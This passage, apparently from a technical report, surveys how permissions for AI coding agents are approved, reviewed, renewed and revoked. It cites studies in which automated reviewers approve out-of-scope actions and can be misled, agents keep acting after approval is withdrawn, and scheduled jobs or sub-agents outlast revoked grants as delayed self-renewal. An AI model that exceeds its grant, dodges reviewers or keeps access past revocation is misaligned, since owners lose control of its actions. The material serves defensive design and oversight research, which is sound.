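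*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared the two sources of information using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description of an action, and 98% when they saw a card that trusted software had built from the recorded tool call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text. The experiment did not include human approvers, who might read the card less carefully.

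In the running example, the agent could truthfully write at 10:00 that it needs more time to confirm its fix. The issuer's records would give the owner a more useful account:

- The agent last changed the code at 09:20.
- It has since made 20 status checks and no changes.
- The build is still in the queue.
- If the owner does nothing, write access ends and read-only status checks continue.

By 17:00, the second line would show 230 status checks. An owner could see in a few seconds that the agent is waiting.

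#### Asking only about what nobody can undo

An issuer can save a person's attention for actions that would be hard to reverse. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* already considered whether they could undo an action, and the study suggests that prompts should show whether an action is reversible. In the running example, the owner can restore an edited file from the repository's history, so the issuer might renew editing rights without asking, up to a fixed deadline. It would still ask before the agent deleted a database or released the code to customers.

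An action can be reversible and still be outside the agent's authority. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that Codex's automated reviewer can approve out-of-scope actions. The reviewer rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one test with clearly stated limits, it gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating. It approved 16 of them, citing reversibility, limited scope or small scale in 15 cases.

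Disclosure is also easy to overlook under this rule, because reading a private file changes nothing, but nobody can take the information back once the agent has sent it elsewhere. Approval for an irreversible action should therefore cover only that action and expire quickly, particularly since delayed operations can outlast their approvals, as Zhou and Zhang warn.

### How automated reviewers decide

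An automated reviewer receives a proposed action with some of its context and approves or denies it. In Claude Code, the user's rules and a list of safe actions first settle most cases, then a language model classifier decides the rest in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before giving a final answer.

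In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, it raised the share wrongly approved from 6.6% to 17%.

Published error rates vary enormously.

| Test | Reviewer | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
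| Anthropic, real tool calls | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to testers | Claude Code | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic bad actions and real traffic | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

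The companies mostly tested actions that were dangerous in themselves, whereas nearly all the bad actions in the ambiguous tasks broke limits that the user had not stated. On those tasks, Yang, Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could tell bad actions from good ones. The reviewers did much better once the request included the limits. A renewal request can include these limits because the issuer already has a record of the grant's scope and term.

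A low miss rate can also be misleading. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, wrong approvals fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a denial. This default limited wrong approvals, but it also blocked many more legitimate actions. In another set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

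#### Whether the reviewer is independent

A reviewer that reads the agent's explanation can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from the record the classifier reads, leaving the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, including the removed material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions.

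Codex's reviewer receives more context, including the agent's visible messages and tool outputs but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI. This gives a planted instruction more ways to reach the reviewer, but it also supplies facts that the command may lack. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers who were told the limits approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them.

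An issuer can avoid much of this trade-off by supplying the facts itself. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a field that lets other software add context for the classifier. In the running example, trusted software could use it to report that the build is still queued and that the agent has changed nothing since 09:20. The reviewer would then not depend on the agent's own account.

Even with the agent's text removed, the reviewer may misread an instruction in the same way as the agent if the two models had similar training. In the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as both agent and reviewer, and the other two products used models from a single vendor for both roles.

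#### Choosing between the reviewer and the person

The case for automated review is strongest where the alternative is a person who approves almost everything. If an automated reviewer wrongly approved 17% of unneeded renewals, the probability of access surviving eight of them would be at most 0.17, even if the reviewer's errors were perfectly correlated. For people who approve 93%, the probability ranges from 0.56 if their errors are independent to 0.93 if they are perfectly correlated. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer's performance also stayed level as sessions grew longer.

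Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

The case against automated review is strongest where a person would otherwise check requests carefully. Anthropic itself says that automated review is arguably a step backwards for such a person and should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

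In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook an earlier remark or approval for consent to the action. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with every renewal, because each request follows an earlier approval of the same access. The issuer can reduce the risk by asking whether the agent needs access now and showing what has changed since the last decision.

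Some of these decisions don't need a model. A fixed rule could refuse the 10:00 renewal because the agent has not written anything for 40 minutes. An agent could get around that rule by making a trivial change every half hour, but a reviewer might catch this by comparing the changes with the task. The issuer could then ask the owner only when an action is irreversible or the reviewer has refused several times.

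## What is still under way when a permission ends

When a pinhole closes, the firewall blocks the next packet because it checks every packet as it arrives. An agent's actions may continue after the issuer ends its grant, because many services check permission when they accept a request but carry out the request later. Some services also keep a copy of the permission and don't consult the issuer again.

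Suppose the agent in the running example loses write access at 10:00, its final renewal time. By then it may have put one job in a queue and scheduled another for midnight. It may also have started a sub-agent with a separate credential, or read private data. Ending the grant does not by itself affect any of these.

### Services that still accept a revoked token

In *Am I revoking my access tokens correctly?*, a thread on the forum of the login company Okta, a developer revoked an access token and confirmed with Okta's server that it was inactive, but the developer's own service kept accepting it. The reply pointed to local validation, in which a service checks a token's signature and expiry time itself instead of asking the server that issued it. A revocation may then have no effect until the token expires. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* also warns that revoked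 tokens stop working at the next validation, which may not be immediate.

A deadline written into the token avoids this delay, because the service can enforce it with its own clock. This is a good reason to let grants expire instead of relying on someone to revoke them.

API Evangelist (2026) describes a proposal to measure the delay in revoking access by the harm it allows. The measure resembles Parakhin's measure of exposure, but it uses the time a revocation takes instead of the credential's lifetime, and multiplies the result by the average irreversible harm per action.

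An operator may also think a revocation is complete when it isn't. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway, the checkpoint in front of a tool, starts refusing calls.
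6. No forbidden effect occurs during a fixed observation period.

They tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on a network with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Once both receivers had stored the revocation, a firewall rule stopped one of them from passing it on. Of the 225 calls that followed, 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of machines.

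By design, exactly 112 calls went through the disconnected gateways, so the proportion does not measure how often such faults happen. But an operator who saw only the first four stages could not have told this revocation from a successful one.

Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, that chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 effects on files and databases.

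### Requests that a service has already accepted

A service may have accepted a request before the grant ended but not yet carried it out. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel such a request. Cancelling it requires the service's cooperation.

Cancelling the agent's run may not stop its actions either. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, used small scripted programs without a language model to test the stop controls of six frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation did not reach.

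Timeouts varied more. In three frameworks, the effect could happen after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK does not allow its own timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. This is the safest of these behaviours because the developer learns of the problem in advance.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that runs long jobs and resumes them after crashes. A job that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped in time. An otherwise identical job that did not report back still carried out its action after the cancellation. Temporal documents this behaviour, but an operator who presses a stop button may not know which kind of job is running.

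A person's refusal can come too late as well. If an agent starts two actions together and only one needs approval, the other may go ahead while the person decides. Khan found this in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 effects in the same step as an approval request happened during the pause. An owner who refuses a request may wrongly assume that the other actions waited too.

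Khan's remedy is to route every effect through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per write, but it works only if no effect can bypass it.

### A job scheduled before the deadline

At 09:50, the agent in the running example could schedule a job to push another change at midnight. The scheduler accepts the job because the agent still has write access. If the scheduler runs the job with its own credential, or obtains a new one on the agent's behalf, the change reaches the repository 14 hours after the grant ended. This is a delayed form of self-renewal that takes one call instead of hundreds and does not require the agent to keep running.

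Coding agents can commonly schedule tasks for later. Anthropic suggests using Claude Code's scheduled tasks to check back on a long build, as the agent in the running example is doing. Those tasks belong to a session, and resuming the session restores any that have not expired. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on its servers, even when the user's computer is off.

A task can also outlast the permission settings that applied when the agent created it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that resuming a suspended session restores its scheduled tasks but not its permission mode.

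Some schedulers set their own limits. Recurring tasks in the coding agent Qoder expire seven days after creation, which is still 167 hours longer than a one-hour grant. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can schedule its own work sessions, with a default limit of 20 unsupervised cycles an hour. When the agent reaches the limit, the scheduler skips jobs until the next hour. This limits how often the agent works but not for how long, so it could run 480 cycles a day indefinitely.

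A scheduler could prevent delayed self-renewal by storing each job with the grant that authorised it and checking that grant again when the job is due. At midnight the check would fail because the grant had expired, and the job would need a new decision from the issuer. Flagging the job at 09:50 would be even better, because it is due after the deadline and the owner is awake to decide.

### Sub-agents that keep their own credentials

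As South warned, ending an agent's access may leave its sub-agents' tokens valid. Chen and Su note that the OAuth standard for revoking tokens has no mechanism for revoking sub-agents' tokens along with their parent's, in a draft that they submitted to the IETF and that lapsed in October 2026. Heartbeats such as Deochake's would cut off the sub-agents when their parent stops, provided that every service checks for the heartbeats.

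Revoking all the access delegated through an agent can stop legitimate work or leave some of that access in place. Suppose agents A and B have each authorised a shared agent C, which has in turn authorised D. If A withdraws its delegation and the issuer cuts off C and everything below it, B's legitimate work stops too. If D belongs to another organisation, the issuer may not know that D exists, and D could keep its access even after C has lost all its authority.

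Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct set of agents to cut off. Let *G* be the network of delegations and reach(*G*) the set of agents connected to an original source of authority by at least one valid chain. When somebody withdraws delegation *e*, the agents that should lose access are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

This set contains the agents that had authority before the withdrawal but have none after it. If only A withdraws, the set is empty because C and D still have authority through B.

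An issuer also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If A and B both withdraw, C and D should lose access. But if the issuer checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other delegation still supports C, so it revokes nothing.

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 LangGraph workflows 20 times each. In 13 of the workflows, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Their method preserved access in all 320 cases where an agent still had another valid source and a simple cascading revocation would have cut it off. The method treats each source as sufficient alone, so it doesn't suit systems where two parties must both approve.

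### Shutting down everything that one authority started

If C keeps running, it may still be working on a job that A gave it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026) addresses this problem with a protocol for root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original authorisation from which an agent and its sub-agents derive their access. Quiescence means that the root can no longer cause any new effect, even if some of the same agents keep working under another authority.

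The paper's counterexample shows that work can continue despite the usual signs of a successful shutdown. An agent working under root A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task and receives confirmation, successfully revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker picks it up and completes the purchase or other action the reservation was for.

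Shutting down the remote worker would prevent this, but the worker may also be serving root B. If the operator leaves it running, it may complete A's job using B's authority.

#### Barriers and messages in transit

The protocol first retires the root in a permanent record. The issuer then refuses to create or extend access under that root. This does not stop agents that already have access, so each service that can accept an effect must also install a barrier that rejects requests that depend on the retired root.

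The barriers go up at slightly different times, so a service may accept a request after the root has been retired but before its own barrier is in place. The protocol does not stop these requests, but each service issues a signed receipt for every effect they have, which gives the operator a complete list of those effects.

Messages in transit need separate treatment because a message can be travelling between two services while the sender reports an empty outgoing queue and the receiver an empty incoming one. Each message therefore has a unique number, and the protocol requires exactly one of three outcomes for it: a service covered by the shutdown accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.

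When a permission ends, a shared worker can continue a job that relied on it only if another current permission covers that exact job. The switch to that permission has to be explicit and must not widen what the job may do.

The operator receives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and shows nothing still live. "Not quiescent" means the evidence shows something still live, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. A verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" can change to "quiescent" only with new evidence, however long the operator waits.

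#### Seventeen tests and an inventory

The protocol produced the expected outcome in all 17 tests. Seven of them tracked an effect that a worker had scheduled before the shutdown began.

| What happened during the shutdown | Tests | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| The controller cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| The controller also retired the root | 1 | Accepted |
| The service also installed a barrier | 2 | Rejected |
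| The barrier was in place, and the system restarted or a process held outdated records | 2 | Rejected |

The comparison shows that the barrier stopped the effect, since cancelling the task and retiring the root were not enough. A separately written checker matched all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide violations. The tests ran on local software with harmless simulated effects, so they show that the program follows the protocol but not that commercial services can supply the evidence it needs.

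The guarantee also assumes that every route by which the root can cause an effect has been registered. If a registered service cannot report what it holds, the verdict is "indeterminate". A route missing from the register is more dangerous, because the protocol will not check it and could return "quiescent" while it is still open. Agents make this assumption hard to satisfy, since one with a shell tool could create a timer on another machine or connect to an unregistered service.

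### Checking permission when the effect becomes permanent

A full shutdown is too elaborate to run every time a one-hour grant expires. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule for individual actions, called commit-time authorisation. The commit is the last moment when a service can still withhold an effect, such as just before it updates a database or publishes code. The service must check permission at that moment, in the same indivisible operation as the change, because permission can end between a separate check and the change.

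At the commit, at least one complete justification must cover the exact effect:

- The grant must be live.
- The facts it depended on must still hold.
- Any steps that had to come first must be complete.
- The request must match the effect that the grant allows.
- The route by which the request arrived must still be open.

All of these have to come from the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Somebody edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws approval 4. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would find approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second, even though no live approval covers version 8.

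#### Seventeen published flaws

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, Claude Code could install a plugin from the latest commit on a branch when the user had approved a specific version.

In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if somebody had rewritten it since. In the case closest to an expired grant, OpenClaw ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action, although the receiving machine may carry it out later.

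Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common these flaws are across products.

#### What five models did when permission changed

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents would stop on their own. Five models each worked on 18 tasks and were told to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal, while in others it received either a notice of the change or a tool for checking the current status. The table covers runs in which the service itself did not check, and counts those in which an agent completed its task through an unauthorised effect.

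| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer some requests, so its remaining runs are a selected group.

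Without a signal that something had changed, every model usually went ahead. In some of these runs, the agent could not have discovered the change. But even when its ordinary tools would have revealed it, each model completed more than half of the tasks without authority.

The notice prevented nearly all unauthorised effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but Qwen often sent its write together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it. The status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12.

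An issuer should therefore notify the agent when a grant ends, but it can't rely on the notice, because the agent may have no chance to read it. In another test, LangChain requested approval for a write, the relevant facts changed, and LangChain then applied the write without checking again. This happened with all 28 writes in 23 runs. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so even a careful model could not have intervened.

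Ordinary measures of success also do not detect the problem. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit.

#### Publishing code after the grant has gone

The test closest to the running example used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix an old bug in a Python library, test the fix, and publish it to production. Each model did two such tasks, each twice, under every condition.

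In one condition, the owner silently revoked permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. The publishing service checked only that the code was in the expected state. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests, so nothing about the work would have alerted the owner.

When the service checked the grant as part of the publishing operation, it refused every attempt made under a revoked grant and allowed all 12 legitimate ones. After the refusal, the three models published to a separately authorised staging site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even when they had permission, so their results show little about how they would respond to a refusal.

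The checking software, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds on average to the authorisation step compared with a simpler authoriser. The complete operation took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, so the added delay is not a serious objection.

The harder case is a permission held by one service and a resource held by another, since they can't easily perform one indivisible operation together. CommitGate then uses a reservation, which is a single-use permission for one exact effect that expires after a short time *τ*. If each service's clock may be wrong by up to *ε*, the effect can happen up to

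*τ* + 2*ε*

after the issuer makes the reservation, even if the owner revokes the original grant in between. A shorter reservation narrows this gap but can block legitimate work. In a test with 16 workers sharing one client program and changing different targets, almost no attempts finished within 100 milliseconds, while about 99% finished within a second.

### Information that the agent has already read

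None of these checks affects what the agent has learned. If it read a private file at 09:15, the contents may still be in its context or stored memory after 10:00. Neither root-scoped quiescence nor commit-time authorisation covers information that has already been disclosed.

The issuer can still control where the information goes next, for example by keeping Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's permanent labels on the session. Discarding the agent's context would also help, unless the agent had saved a copy elsewhere.

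### When access ends in the middle of the work

Strictly enforcing a permission's expiry can leave work half done. Suppose an agent has to rename a database field and update the code that uses it. If its permission expires between the two changes, the program is left broken and the agent can no longer repair it. The owner may not know that anything is wrong.

The problem is worse when the agent does not know whether its last action succeeded. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives the example of an agent issuing a refund. The payment service makes the refund, but its confirmation gets lost. Before a replacement program can resume the task, the person it acts for loses permission to issue refunds. Repeating the request might pay the customer twice. Treating the missing confirmation as a failure might free the money for another use even though it has already been paid out.

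They tested four ways of recovering on LangGraph and Temporal, using scripted programs rather than a language model. The 336 test histories differed in when the interruption happened, whether permission changed, and whether the payment service could recognise duplicates or report past refunds. Both systems ran the same recovery code and, as expected, gave the same results.

| Recovery method | Histories handled correctly, of 42 | Tasks correctly completed | Histories with duplicate refunds |
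|---|---|---|---|
| Send again under the old permission | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Check permission, then send again | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the same request number | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Look up the earlier request and never resend | 42 | 21 | 0 |

Checking permission before resending was not enough, because an agent that is allowed to issue a refund may still issue it twice. Reusing the request number prevented this only while the payment service could recognise duplicates.

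The last method needs a separate read-only permission that remains after write access is lost. This permission lets the program check what has already happened but not cause another refund. In six histories the program could not determine the outcome, so it left it marked as unknown and kept the money set aside. An empty search result does not rule out a refund, since the original request may still be in progress.

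Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the recovery methods, the simulated payment service and the checker themselves, and they tested only one kind of action. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about recovery in general. A stronger reason for the separate permission is that, without it, a program that has lost write access can only guess.

#### Stopping safely

An agent is easier to stop safely if a deadline cannot leave its changes half made. It can prepare its edits on a separate branch and publish them in one operation. In the OpenHands test, publishing was a single Git transaction, so when the service rejected it, production did not change.

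Some work can't be arranged this way. In those cases, the issuer should warn the agent before the deadline, stop it from starting new changes, and leave enough time to finish or undo the current one. The issuer also has to keep a record of requests whose outcome is unknown. After the deadline, the agent or its replacement may need read access to find out whether those requests succeeded, and perhaps permission to restore a known earlier version.

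Restarting from saved progress is not always safe. Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that a system should explicitly choose a starting point that the evidence supports and a recovery action that its permissions allow. If it can't find both, it should not continue automatically. In their tests, an agent could restore its files accurately and finish its task even when it restarted from a point the rules did not allow.

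#### Providing a fallback

A fallback lets the agent do something useful after a refusal, but the fallback needs its own permission. In the OpenHands test, the owner had approved staging separately, the agent had instructions on when to use it, and the staging grant could not be used to publish to production. Without those conditions, an agent trying to finish its task might find a way around the refusal.

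Agents do not always find a permitted alternative. In Santos-Grueiro's study of 18 tasks, each model faced 42 cases in which it could recover legitimately, for example by completing a missing step or getting current information. GPT recovered in 30 cases, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In another 66 cases, the owner had withdrawn authority without replacing it, and the only correct response was to stop.

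Permission to clean up can also become a way of keeping access. If it lasted until the cleanup was finished, an agent could extend it by leaving the cleanup unfinished. At 10:00 in the running example, the issuer could replace write access with permission to restore the last version that passed its tests. That permission would allow one use and expire at 10:10, even if the build was still queued.
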